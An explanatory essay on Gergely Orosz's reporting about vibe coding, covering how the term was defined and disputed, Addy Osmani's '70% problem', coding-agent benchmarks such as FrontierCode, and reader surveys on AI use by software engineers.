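# Gergely Orosz on "vibe coding" and the limits of AI-generated software

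## Who Gergely Orosz is and what "vibe coding" means

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person tells an AI system in plain language what a program should do, lets it write the code, and judges the result by running it instead of reading the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. Merriam-Webster listed it as slang the next month, and Collins made it Word of the Year that November, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). By then programmers had been arguing for months about what the term covered. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, has followed the practice as a reporter and as a programmer who uses the tools.

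Orosz worked as an engineer and engineering manager at Uber, Skyscanner and Skype. He writes a blog and a newsletter, both called The Pragmatic Engineer. On the blog, he says he headed mobile, web and backend teams at Uber for four years and built part of its payments system. In April 2025 he announced in *More than one million readers* that the newsletter had passed 1 million subscribers, though its home page has also shown a lower count of over 831,000. Free subscribers get only part of his longer articles.

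Orosz gets his evidence from programming with the tools himself, polling his readers, interviewing engineers and the people who build AI products, and reading press reports. The people who answer his polls already read a newsletter about engineering practice, so he learns a good deal about professional developers and much less about, say, a shop owner building a first app.

Most of his income comes from subscribers, and in his *Ethics Statement* he rules out payment for anything he writes. His podcast has sponsors, many of which make developer tools. The list of *Past podcast sponsors* includes Augment Code and Codeium, which sell AI coding assistants, and CodeRabbit and Sonar, which sell automated code checking. Orosz states that sponsors have no say in an episode and no access to it before release. The sponsors have no obvious common interest in a particular verdict on vibe coding, since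 some sell AI that writes code and others sell protection against bad code, but they all gain if engineers take AI coding seriously.

### How software reaches users

Much of the argument about vibe coding concerns steps that users never see. A program is written as text called code, and all of its code together is the codebase. In his guide *Shipping to Production*, Orosz describes how a change to the codebase reaches users.

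An engineer first writes the change on their own machine and runs it to check that it works. They then write automated tests for awkward cases, such as an empty form, a name with an apostrophe, or two people pressing the same button at once. These tests are small programs that run the main program's code and fail if it gives a wrong result. Next, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase, which shows the added and removed lines in a display called a diff. In code review, a colleague reads the diff to judge whether the change is correct, safe and maintainable. Once the reviewer approves and all the tests pass, the change can go to production, the live system that users depend on.

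Large companies also release changes in stages. In one example Orosz gives, a change goes first to 10% of users in New Zealand, a market small enough for testing, and reaches everyone in the world in six more steps. The team monitors the system throughout. Uber, for instance, tracked the share of people who succeeded in taking a trip. If a change lowered that share, an alert went off and the team behind the change had to find out why.

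Orosz does not hold every project to this standard. He places "YOLO shipping" (you only live once) at the opposite extreme, where someone edits the live system directly, skips the review and waits to see what happens. He considers that justifiable for products with almost no users, including many side projects and prototypes (working drafts made to show or test an idea). So engineers were skipping these steps, sometimes with good reason, before AI could write their code.

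### What Karpathy described

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published his description on X on 2 February 2025. It is 185 words long (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025, *Vibe coding*). He was using Composer, the agent mode of the code editor Cursor. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a task is done. Karpathy dictated his requests and hardly touched the keyboard. He asked it, for example, to halve the padding on a sidebar because he felt too lazy to find it in the code himself.

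The software developer Simon Willison reprinted the post in full a few weeks later. Its details matter because people have since used "vibe coding" to mean many other things. Karpathy accepted every change the tool suggested and no longer read the diffs, so neither he nor anyone else reviewed the code. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back without comment. This usually made the error go away, but nobody learned what had caused it. The code grew beyond what he could readily understand, and he admitted that he would have to read through it for a while to catch up. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug disappeared.

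Vibe coding keeps only the first step of the ordinary process, running the program and looking at it. Karpathy mentions no automated tests and no second person reading the code. But he specified the kind of project he had in mind, calling the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". He is an expert programmer who could have read the code and chose not to. In a post a year later, reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), he described the original as a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet".

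### The dispute over the word

In March 2025, Willison (2025), a co-creator of the web framework Django, complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying the term to any code that AI had helped to write. He defines vibe coding as "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that powers these tools. If a model writes every line but a programmer reviews it, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, Willison calls that software development. His rule for production code is to commit nothing he could not explain. He did not object to vibe coding itself, and had published more than 80 small experiments built that way.

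Addy Osmani, an engineering leader at Google who had described the "70% problem" in a guest post for The Pragmatic Engineer in January 2025, reached a similar position through a book. Its working title was *Vibe Coding: The Future of Programming*, and Willison publicly criticised it for stretching the term. By September the book had been retitled *Beyond Vibe Coding*. Its new description, quoted by Willison (2025) in a piece also titled *Beyond Vibe Coding*, defines vibe coding as running the AI's code without reading it first. Osmani contrasts this with "AI-assisted engineering", in which people write specifications first and work with AI tools to build a product that is maintainable and secure as well as functional, and an engineer designs, reviews and takes responsibility for the result.

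In June 2025, Orosz reported in *Vibe Coding as a software engineer* that he had tried several times to vibe code in the strict sense, without looking at the code, and had failed. Usually this was because the tool stopped for his approval of something, such as a new database schema (the plan of what a database stores and how the pieces connect) or a choice between two approaches. He would then glance at what it had done and sometimes intervene. He knew what he wanted to build and roughly how, and he found it hard to pretend that he knew nothing about code.

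Orosz compared vibe coding to switching on a car's self-driving mode and moving to the back seat. In his own sessions he mostly let the AI drive but occasionally steered, as if changing lanes or taking an exit. He had given up most of the control but still paid some attention, so he questioned whether this was vibe coding or AI-assisted coding. He decided it was vibe coding "to a good extent", and for the rest of the article he used the term to mean handing control to an AI tool to write all the code. He noted that the strict definition is clear enough for people who cannot read code, since they have no choice but to hand over control, but less clear for engineers.

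Willison and Osmani define vibe coding by whether anybody read the code, while Orosz's wording depends on who wrote it. In mid-2025 the two tests often gave the same result, because an engineer who cared about the code still typed some of it. They give different results once AI writes nearly everything, a situation that Orosz was already calling "no longer a hypothetical question" in January 2026. Read literally, his working definition would then include a large part of careful professional work, and the term would no longer distinguish the risky part. Willison's definition would still do so, but it has a weakness that Orosz ran into, which is that glancing at a database schema is neither reading the code nor ignoring it.

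Observations of programmers at work suggest that his experience was common. Sarkar and Drosos analysed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers who thought aloud as they built software and described their work as vibe coding. These programmers skimmed the generated code, tried out the application, and edited the code by hand when they saw fit. They debugged partly with AI and partly by hand. The sample was only five videos from an initial 35, and everyone in it had programming experience, so the finding covers people like Orosz but not beginners. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and also found more checking than Karpathy's description suggests. Of the 157 sources they counted on working methods, 69 reported tests or similar checks on the generated code. Their minimum definition of vibe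 coding doesn't specify how much the code is reviewed, however, so part of this result may come from writers who also use the term for careful work.

The press has not settled on a definition either. As late as September 2026, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *What is vibe coding and why does it get so much hate?*, on the technology site Engadget, that vibe coding is more about letting AI handle small problems along the way than about having it build software from scratch. That is close to the reverse of what Orosz means.

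### One app, three ways

Suppose a tennis club wants a web page where members can book a court, and the first version of the code has a flaw that gives two members the same court if they press "book" in the same second.

A strict vibe coder describes a court-booking page to an AI tool and accepts whatever it produces. She books a court, sees the booking in the calendar, and sends the link to the club. The page has a flaw that appears only when other people are using it too, so she doesn't learn of it until the first busy Saturday. She pastes the complaint into the tool, accepts the next change, and books a court again. The booking works, but it also worked before the change, so her test doesn't show whether the flaw is fixed.

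An engineer working in Orosz's looser manner also lets the agent write every line. But when the agent stops for approval of the database schema, he looks at it and notices that nothing prevents two bookings for the same court and hour. He asks for a rule against this and lets the agent continue. This version is better, but only where he happened to look. If the code for cancelling a booking lets any member cancel anyone else's, he may well miss it.

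In AI-assisted engineering, the engineer starts by writing down the rules that a court takes one booking per hour and that members can cancel only their own bookings. The agent may again write all the code, along with a test that sends two bookings at the same moment and another that tries to cancel someone else's booking. The engineer reads the diff and a colleague reviews the pull request before the page goes live. This takes longer, and it wouldn't be worth the time for a page that only its maker will use.

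### Agentic engineering

By early 2026 the careful end of this range had a new name. Willison had proposed "vibe engineering" in October 2025, only partly as a joke. On 4 February 2026 Karpathy suggested "agentic engineering" instead. He chose "agentic" because programmers now mostly direct and oversee agents, writing almost none of the code directly, and "engineering" because doing this well takes expertise (quoted in jlw-newsletter's *Vibe Coding*). Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, adopted the term the same day, partly because a chief technology officer would not want the word "vibe" associated with a payment system. His method is largely his AI-assisted engineering with agents doing the implementation. The developer plans before prompting, reviews the agent's code as strictly as a colleague's, tests relentlessly, and stays responsible for the system once it runs. Later that month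 Willison added a note to *Vibe engineering* conceding that Karpathy's term was winning.

Despite the new name, the two practices soon overlapped in Willison's own work. In May 2026, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026) that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even in production code. For routine jobs, such as fetching records from a database and returning them in a standard format, he has come to expect the code to be right. By his definition of the year before, that part of his work is vibe coding, although he still has the agent write tests and can draw on 25 years of experience. He defends the habit by comparing it to work at a large company, where an engineer who needs another team's image-resizing service reads the instructions, uses it, and opens the code only if something goes wrong. But he acknowledges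 that Claude Code, the agent he uses, lacks the reputation that a human team has to protect. He also wrote that each time unread code turns out to be fine, the risk grows that he will trust it at the wrong moment.

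## The 70% problem: why AI-built software stalls before it is finished

*The 70% problem*, which Osmani published on his own newsletter in December 2024, describes why AI-built software so often stays unfinished. Orosz ran an edited version on 5 January 2025 as *How AI-assisted coding will change software engineering*, with his own thoughts added at the end. Karpathy's post gave vibe coding its name four weeks later.

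Osmani had been at Google for 12 years and led the team responsible for developers' experience of the Chrome browser. Engineers were telling him that AI had made them dramatically more productive, yet the software he used every day didn't seem to be getting better. He suspected that coding speed had never been what limited quality. The essay also reached readers outside programming. That same month the networking blog ipSpace.net recommended it in *Worth Reading* (2024), on the grounds that anyone who hoped AI would configure their network equipment would have the same trouble.

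### Where the number comes from

The 70% figure comes from a post on X by Peter Yang, who is not an engineer. Osmani reprints the post in his book *Beyond Vibe Coding*. AI had taken Yang 70% of the way, but the last 30% was frustrating because new bugs kept setting him two steps back for each step forward. Yang thought he could probably have fixed them if he had known how the code worked. Since he didn't, he wondered whether he was learning much.

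So the 70% figure is one person's unmeasured impression, which Osmani recognised from what he had seen elsewhere. When Orosz interviewed him for The Pragmatic Engineer's *Beyond Vibe Coding with Addy Osmani* (2025), Osmani put it at "very roughly" 70% of a working application. In his book, he describes it as 70% of the requirements. It can't be 70% of the time, because in a later, shorter entry, also called *The 70% Problem*, Osmani writes that the last 30% takes longer than everything before it. In the interview, Orosz mentioned founders and product managers who expected to turn a prototype into a real product in a day or two and needed 10, 20 or 30. If the prototype takes one day and the rest takes 20, the first 70% takes less than 5% of the total time.

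### Two steps back

The first draft comes quickly because most of it is routine. Osmani describes the 70% as patterned work that follows common frameworks and familiar approaches. He told Orosz that models learn from public code, and that the patterns in that code tend to just about work but are not necessarily the most secure, fastest or most accessible.

Then the user notices a small bug. The AI suggests a sensible-looking change, which breaks something else. The user asks the AI to fix that, and the fix creates two more problems. Osmani calls this the "two steps back" pattern.

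Suppose the tennis club is in London and its vibe coder builds the booking page in July. The server runs on UTC, the world's reference time, which is an hour behind London time in summer and the same as London time in winter. The generated code subtracts an hour when it saves a booking and adds an hour when it displays one. It correctly stores an 18:00 booking as 17:00, shows it as 18:00, and emails a reminder an hour before play.

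At the end of October the clocks go back, and reminders start arriving two hours before play. She pastes in the complaint, and the AI stops subtracting the hour. This corrects the reminders for new bookings, but the page still adds an hour, so a new 18:00 booking appears as 19:00. She reports this too, and the AI removes the added hour. New bookings now look right, but older ones are still stored an hour early. A member who booked 18:00 in September sees 17:00 on the page, and the page offers the 18:00 slot to somebody else. One bug has become two, and a third will appear in March, when the clocks go forward and reminders arrive just as play begins.

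Each change was a reasonable response to the complaint that prompted it. But the code wrongly assumed that London is always an hour ahead of UTC. This one mistake caused all the problems, and no complaint mentioned it. A programmer who had seen this kind of bug before would notice that the trouble began on the weekend the clocks changed, make the code follow London's actual time-zone rules, and correct the stored bookings once. Osmani thinks the loop is so painful for non-engineers because they can report what they see but don't understand the program well enough to work out the cause.

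Experts run into this problem too. Osmani told Orosz that the night before, he had asked a model several times to fix code that looked right but didn't work. The model kept making changes but never got to the underlying problem. He planned to debug the code by hand that evening, which he could do because he had been reading it as it was written.

### What the last 30% contains

Most of Osmani's examples are problems that don't show when the builder tries out the program alone. His later entry lists a function that receives no list at all where it expects an empty one, as might happen with a member who has never booked a court. It also lists the race condition, a fault that depends on two things happening at nearly the same moment, like the club's double booking. The other examples in that entry are security holes in plausible-looking code, missing support for disabled users, and the places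 where a new piece has to fit the existing system. The original essay has more everyday cases, such as error messages that ordinary users can't understand and pages that are very slow on older phones.

Osmani observed that senior engineers constantly revised the code AI gave them. They broke it into smaller pieces and added proper handling for errors and for edge cases the AI had missed. They also tightened the definitions of what data each part accepts and questioned the overall design. Junior engineers more often accepted the output unchanged, which led to what Osmani calls "house of cards code", code that looks complete but collapses under real use.

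From this he concludes that AI helps experienced developers more than beginners, though one might expect the opposite from tools that let anybody program. He compares the AI to an eager junior colleague who writes quickly and needs constant correction. Senior engineers use it to speed up work they already understand, while juniors often use it to find out what to do and can't tell when the answer is out of date or unsafe. Beginners who never have to work out why the code fails also don't learn to debug, so they have to keep going back to the AI.

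Osmani bases this claim on observing dozens of teams and gives no measurements. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as help. A beginner may gain more than a senior engineer, because he gets a prototype he couldn't have built at all, while the senior engineer only builds faster what he could have built anyway. But Osmani's conclusion is about software that strangers can rely on, and his reasoning about that is persuasive, because someone has to notice the missing pieces before anyone can ask for them.

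He therefore advised non-engineers to use AI for the prototype, then take the time to understand what it had produced and learn some programming along the way. He admitted that this takes patience, which many people hope AI will spare them. He expected the gap to narrow as the tools improved, but in his view it hadn't narrowed much ten months after the guest post. In a November 2025 talk, *AI's 70% Problem*, he said that edge cases, security and fitting code into a production system were as hard as ever.

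### What Orosz added

Orosz agreed with the essay and set it in a longer history, starting with how little of the work is coding. In his notes to the guest post, he cited Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, as putting coding at around 15–20% of the time spent. Brooks published *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975, and Orosz still treats it as a classic in *What Changed in 50 Years of Computing*. Orosz wrote that AI tools were already a great help with building, but he listed seven other parts of making good software and asked how useful the tools were for those.

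He also pointed out that people have hoped since the 1960s to get working software without developers. They have succeeded for simple things, and anyone can now make a website with WordPress or Webflow without seeing code. But the further a tool takes its user from the code, the harder it becomes to specify exactly what the program should do. For example, "Members can book a court" doesn't specify how far ahead they can book, how often, or what happens when it rains. Unless somebody decides these details, the program will follow the tool's defaults.

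Orosz's last point was that if more people can create software, there will be more software to maintain. Businesses that build their own tools will eventually find them too complicated to manage and call in professionals, so demand for experienced engineers could rise. One reader, replying to the guest post, asked where those engineers would come from if nobody hired juniors any more, which the article doesn't answer.

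The first half of this forecast has held up. By June 2026, Orosz reported in *Ideas* (2026) that developers were producing at least twice as much code as six months earlier, which he considered a problem for quality and reliability. The second half assumes that the owner of an unmanageable program will turn to an engineer, but the owner might turn to a newer model instead, which was hardly an option when Orosz made the forecast.

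### How much faster can a project go?

According to the blogger jsr6720, Brooks put coding at one sixth of a project's timeline. A 60-week project would then include 10 weeks of coding. If AI made the coding instant, 50 weeks would remain, and the project would go 1.2 times as fast. If coding took 20% of the time, the top of the range that Orosz cites, the speedup would be 1.25 times. On this reasoning, an engineer could be right that AI writes code ten times as fast as he does, while his company's customers would barely notice.

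The calculation assumes that AI doesn't shorten the other 50 weeks. This was nearly true in January 2025, when Orosz knew of only one generally available coding agent, Devin, which cost $500 a month and had mixed early reviews. Agents now also draft plans, write and run tests, and look for the cause when a test fails. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic says its latest model tests its own work as it goes and finds root causes that earlier models missed. This is Anthropic's claim about its own product, but such work lies outside the one sixth that Brooks assigned to coding. If agents also halved the other 50 weeks, the project would take 25 weeks and go 2.4 times as fast.

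Whatever doesn't speed up limits how far this can go. Willison's *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (April 2026) has a section headed "The bottleneck has moved to testing". jsr6720 thinks the limit is people, because no amount of AI will get the heads of sales, engineering and marketing to agree on one plan. Orosz's argument still holds in this form, although the 1.2 figure does not.

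### From 70% to 80%

In January 2026 Osmani revised his account in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*. Karpathy had just reported that he went from writing about 80% of his code himself, with autocomplete, to leaving 80% of it to agents within a few weeks in late 2025. Orosz was making a similar change, and wrote about the sense of loss it brought in *The grief when AI writes most of the code*.

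The new percentage only partly updates the old one. Yang's 70% described how close an application was to being finished, while Karpathy's 80% describes how much of the code agents write. Osmani uses 80% in both senses. A team could let agents write every line and still be stuck with a program that is 70% done.

He is also careless with one piece of his evidence, a poll of 5,000 developers by the programmer Armin Ronacher. Early in the essay he says 44% of them write less than 10% of their code by hand and another 26% write between 10% and 50%. Later he says 44% write more than 90% by hand. These groups add up to 114%, so at least one figure is wrong, and the poll can't show how widespread Karpathy's way of working had become.

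The essay is more useful on the errors agents make. Following Karpathy, Osmani argues that agents now make conceptual errors and seldom make syntax errors, the slips in a programming language's grammar that stop a program from running. An agent gets something wrong early on, doesn't ask, and builds a whole feature on the mistake. At the tennis club, it might assume that every member has his own account, when the club sells family memberships. The booking limits, reminders and bills would all follow from that assumption, and every test would pass, since the agent would have written the tests on the same assumption. In the older loop, the user at least saw the program break. Here he may discover the error only several pull requests later, when much other code depends on it.

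Agents also write too much code. Osmani describes them producing 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then simplifying the code immediately when someone asks whether there is a simpler way. In such cases the model could have written the shorter version from the start, but the user had to know enough to ask. Agents also leave old code in place after replacing it, and they sometimes change nearby code unrelated to the task.

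All this adds to what Osmani, borrowing a term from Jeremy Twei, calls comprehension debt, the gap between the code a team owns and the code it understands. In one case, Claude built a feature that Osmani had been putting off for days. The tests passed, and he skimmed the code and merged it. Three days later he couldn't explain how it worked.

That story is hard to reconcile with the claim that expertise gets a project through the last 30%. James Phoenix objects to that claim in *The 30% Cliff Is a Comprehension Problem, Not a Knowledge Gap*. He argues that the end of a project is hard because its builders don't understand the code they have become responsible for, and that seniority doesn't help an engineer who never learned how it works. This seems right but incomplete. An engineer who has fallen behind can still read the code by giving up some of the time saved, while Yang couldn't have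 done so with any amount of time. Experience still matters, but it no longer helps automatically, as it did when engineers came to understand a program by writing it.

Osmani limits the 80% to personal projects, first versions that only need to be good enough, and new products built by small teams. He finds that agents do much worse in a large old codebase full of unwritten rules. He thinks the barrier for non-engineers is lower now but still exists.

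### Will better models clean up after themselves?

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, expects most of this to pass. When Karpathy predicted that 2026 would bring a flood of low-quality AI output, in code and elsewhere, Cherny answered that models would get better at writing clean code and repairing existing code. Until then, he recommends having the model review its own work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Cherny works for the company that sells Claude, but he also has unusually extensive experience with it. He submitted 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written entirely by Claude.

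If Cherny is right, comprehension debt matters much less, because the next model can fix code that nobody on the team understands. Osmani agrees that bloat and dead code will decrease but doubts that they will disappear. Better models will probably help more with bloat than with the other kind of error, because they can find and remove bloat in the code, while the code contains nothing about the family memberships. A better model might prompt someone for this information, which would help a great deal, but someone would still have to know the answer and see why it matters.

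Results on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of Devin, give Cherny some support. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether AI-written code passed automated tests, which turned out to be too lenient. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) review 296 AI-written pull requests for three well-known projects. The maintainers would have rejected many that the automated grader passed.

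Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, therefore had more than 20 maintainers write tasks from their own projects and specify what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that fails one scores zero. The rest, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. In one task, the model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 failed because it sent only the first line of a longer warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The result looked the same on screen, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, for example, only the first line would go there. This is a small example of the last 30% missing from code that appears to work.

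Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger changes and stricter requirements. The graders now also look for what a careful engineer would infer without being told, for example that a bug reported in one place exists in a similar place nearby. Scores fell unevenly. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and the open model Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition reports that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still have trouble with unstated intentions and constraints, which is close to Osmani's diagnosis in January. The weakness is a particular problem for beginners, who are the least able to write such specifications.

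In November Anthropic published a comparison in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. An improvement of that size from one version to the next matches at least the first half of Cherny's prediction.

The 49.1% score isn't comparable with Osmani's 70%, so the difference doesn't show that AI has got worse or that half of an application is now left to do. FrontierCode tests single changes to large existing projects, chosen to be difficult and attempted without human guidance, whereas Yang was building something new and could keep prompting. The score also differs from a merge rate because solutions that clear every blocker can still lose marks. A model could reach about 49% by doing half the tasks perfectly, or by clearing the blockers on 70% of them and earning 70% of the available marks on those. Since failed solutions score zero and no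 solution can score above 100%, the share of attempts that cleared every blocker must be at least as high as the score, and is probably higher.

People wouldn't score 100% by this kind of standard either. METR also showed its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68%.

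## What Orosz and his readers use AI coding for, from prototypes to production code

In June 2025 Orosz asked developers which tools they used for vibe coding. Many used the agent mode of an ordinary code editor, as Karpathy had done in Cursor. Others preferred command-line agents, which run in a text window. Orosz was hearing growing enthusiasm for these, and he reasoned that people who don't plan to edit the code themselves may not need an editor. Some also used web platforms that try to build a whole application, usually with a database, and put it online.

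To Orosz, the web platforms seemed meant for people who aren't developers. Lovable and Replit, for example, openly advertise to people with no technical background, and Replit hired the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal to vibe code an app of pickup lines. But Orosz thought developers were much better placed to get something usable out of these platforms, because the tools ran into trouble with anything moderately complex, such as connecting a website to a database. Most of the engineers who mentioned the platforms used them only to prototype user interfaces and show off ideas, and Orosz too thought vibe coding seemed best suited to prototyping. Developers had told him of a few other uses, which he lists only for paying subscribers.

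### Prototypes in place of mock-ups

Osmani said on The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast in October 2025 that these prototypes replace sketches and wireframes (bare outlines of a screen). An engineer or product manager with an idea used to draw one and perhaps ask a designer to improve it. Osmani now vibe codes a working version and posts it in a chat or a pull request. Anyone who tries a prototype of the tennis club's booking page will notice that it takes six clicks to book a court, which a drawing can't show.

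Orosz had heard of a design team at Shopify where every designer has Cursor, an editor made for programmers. The designers draw a screen in the design program Figma, ask Cursor to build it, and show engineers the result. This gives the engineers something interactive to discuss, and the designers aren't asking them to release it. The practice was new to Orosz. The account is second-hand and concerns one team, but it didn't come from a company selling the tools.

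Osmani wouldn't put a prototype like this into production. When he vibe codes, he lets the model choose the architecture and decide much of what the program should do. He considers that fine for exploring an idea, but in production colleagues have to work on the code and users depend on it. Once the prototype has made the idea clear, he writes down what the finished feature must do and has the AI build it from that description, with tests. He expects most prototypes to need rewriting at this point.

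That advice is easier to follow now that code takes less time to write. Willison relays an argument from Jenny Wen, who leads design at Anthropic, that companies developed long design processes because it was a catastrophe if engineers spent three months building the wrong thing. If building takes much less time, designers can take more risks. By the same logic, a team that discards a prototype loses little, since it keeps what it learned about the idea.

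### The change of January 2026

Orosz's own use changed over the following winter break. *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (Orosz, 2026) describes his work on features he had meant to build for months, involving group subscriptions that larger companies could manage themselves and the admin panel he had built for The Pragmatic Engineer. He gave mid-sized tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each time he wrote a prompt, reviewed the output, made sure the tests passed, and prompted again. He also had the AI write new tests, which passed too. He put a few hundred lines of code into production this way.

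He then did the same from his phone while travelling. He connected Claude Code to GitHub, which stores his code, and typed instructions into the Claude app. Claude changed the code, ran the tests it could, and opened pull requests. GitHub automatically ran the remaining tests, and Orosz reviewed and merged the changes on his phone. He conceded that this was low-risk work and that automated tests covered all the business logic (rules such as who may join a group subscription).

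This was vibe coding as Orosz described it in June 2025, but not as Karpathy did, because Orosz read and tested what the tool produced. It still involved less human checking than the traditional process. In the October podcast, Orosz had pointed out that code used to get two reviews, one from the engineer while typing it and another from a colleague. Now the AI did the typing and he merged the changes himself, so his reading was the only human check he describes. He had also noticed that by the second or third day with a tool that was mostly right, he accepted its suggestions less critically, especially when the work wasn't important. Osmani advised keeping certain days or features free of AI, so that engineers still practise solving problems themselves.

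These experiences changed Orosz's mind about a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In March 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing almost all code, and Orosz, like many others, had doubted it. He now wrote that the prediction had come true in December, when AI wrote everything that Boris Cherny contributed to Claude Code. Orosz acknowledged that Cherny has a product to promote, and that outsiders can't easily check the claim because the program's code isn't public. But he had talked to Cherny and trusted him, and Claude Code now generated all the code that Orosz himself committed. If he didn't like something, he prompted again instead of correcting it by hand. He still opened his editor sometimes because he liked to know that he could do the work.

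The experience of two programmers is weak evidence for a forecast about code in general, and both had favourable conditions. Cherny was working on a tool he had created, and Orosz was using popular web technologies, for which models have plenty of training data. Orosz is more careful elsewhere in the article, where he assumes that AI will write at least 90% of the code for many developers and teams during 2026. He expects this to happen first at young startups, which don't mind throwing work away, and on new projects, which have no existing code to understand.

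The following month, at an event in San Francisco, Orosz met an exception, an embedded engineer whom he describes in *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (2026). Nobody else he spoke to there was still resisting agents. Embedded engineers program the computers inside devices, and this one worked in C and in assembly language, which is very close to the processor's own instructions. The engineer still wrote most of the code by hand, but AI already generated between a third and a half of it, and that share was rising.

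Orosz also expected engineers to give AI more well-defined production tasks, as well as refactoring, in which a programmer reorganises code without changing what it does. The team at Cursor, for instance, automatically sends every task in its tracker to an agent, which attempts a solution for a developer to merge or improve. He also expected engineers to be able to work in programming languages they hardly knew. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he says that AI already does a better job than he does in languages he knows less well. This is a real gain, but he is also less likely to recognise a mistake when reviewing code in those languages.

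### Which code still needs a reader

Orosz thought some AI-written code did not need close attention. It may be longer than necessary or duplicate existing code, which he considered perfectly acceptable in a proof of concept or where efficiency is unimportant. He wanted people to keep reading code when they extend mature software or need to avoid security problems, and he advised both testing and reviewing any code whose failure would hurt the business.

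Peter Steinberger, an engineer with about 20 years' experience who created the PDF toolkit PSPDFKit, had gone further in using agents to build new software. In *The creator of Clawd* (2026), a podcast episode subtitled "I ship code I don't read", he told Orosz that he trusts AI to write and test the code. He puts his effort into giving the agent a way to run its work and check whether it succeeded. He calls pull requests "prompt requests", which suggests that he sees the instruction behind a change as more important than the change itself.

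The two positions are compatible as long as Steinberger's software is new and Orosz's warning is about mature software. But the age of a project is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. Steinberger's latest project, the AI agent Clawd, was becoming very popular when he recorded the interview. A security hole can hurt users as soon as they install a program, however new it is. Orosz's more general test, whether a failure would do damage, applies to new software too.

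Willison uses a similar test but bases it on who gets hurt. He is happy for people to vibe code tools for themselves, since any bug hurts only them. He calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible" because it puts their information at risk. Yet by May 2026 he was leaving some routine production code unread himself, because he trusted Claude Code to get it right. It seems reasonable to consider how likely a mistake is as well as the harm it would do, but this depends on him judging correctly which jobs are routine.

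He has also changed what he looks for in other people's software. A long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to show that somebody had taken care over a project. Willison can now produce all three in half an hour, so he would rather know that somebody has used the program every day for two weeks. That is good evidence that the ordinary features work, but it wouldn't have helped the tennis club, because the booking page would have passed a two-week trial in July and the trouble only began when the clocks went back in October.

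Other engineers have had the same argument. In *The Z/L Continuum*, Volkov (2026) recalls a conference where one speaker said that code was free and another insisted that engineers read every line of critical code. He suggests deciding which changes need a human reader and which need stronger automated proof that they work.

### What readers reported in 2026

Early in 2026 Orosz surveyed his subscribers about their use of AI. He received 906 responses and published the main figures in *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*. Of the respondents, 95% used AI tools at least weekly and 55% regularly used agents. In spring 2024, only one or two of his respondents had been experimenting with early agents.

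The Pragmatic Engineer's survey probably overstates how common agents are among programmers in general. Respondents chose to take part, and people who cared about AI tools had more reason to spend 10 to 15 minutes on the form. The median respondent also had 11–15 years of experience, and most lived in Europe or the US.

The most senior engineers, those at "staff" level and above, used agents most. In this group 63% used them regularly, compared with 46% of team leads and engineering managers. Many respondents kept Claude Code open on one side of the screen and an editor on the other to review the agent's changes.

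In *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026*, Orosz divides the respondents' experiences among three types of engineer, whom he calls builders, shippers and coasters. Builders used AI for large changes that are laborious but not technically difficult, as long as the engineer knows what to ask for. They also used it to fix nagging bugs that previously weren't worth the time. Shippers, who like to get things to production quickly, were by far the most enthusiastic, and Orosz says they "praise – or hype up" the tools because they have seen themselves work faster. The complaint about coasters was that they use AI to turn out poor code that other people then have to deal with.

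In May, Orosz published more detailed answers from respondents in *AI's impact on software engineers in 2026*. A staff engineer in Europe described a flood of pull requests from people who didn't understand the codebase or help maintain it. A lead engineer at a small company used to review code very thoroughly, but had lost the motivation to study a giant pull request that even its author clearly hadn't bothered to read. Orosz concluded that AI was lowering the quality of codebases. He based this on the impressions of readers who work in those codebases, not on measurements of the code.

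A junior engineer in Australia thought agents were great for vibe coding and prototypes, where quality doesn't matter much. They were stressful for other work because the engineer couldn't quickly tell whether the output was right and spent a lot of time triple-checking and redoing it. A staff engineer in the US wrote that an agent turns a junior into a faster junior, which fits what Osmani had said about beginners.

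The speedup was often modest. In February, at a conference Orosz hosted, the productivity researcher Laura Tacho presented data from the company DX in which developers estimated that AI saved them about four hours a week, a tenth of a 40-hour week. Tacho also found that incidents affecting customers had doubled at some companies and halved at others, where engineering was already healthy.

### More code than people can read

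By June 2026 Orosz was worried that engineers were reading too little. He wrote in *Slow down to speed up* (2026) that agents had become really good the previous November, and that developers had opened more pull requests since. The pull requests were also getting better, but reviewers couldn't keep up. They had become less strict, and more changes were reaching production without any human review. He connected this with a recent outage at Instagram. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but nobody can read as fast as an agent writes.

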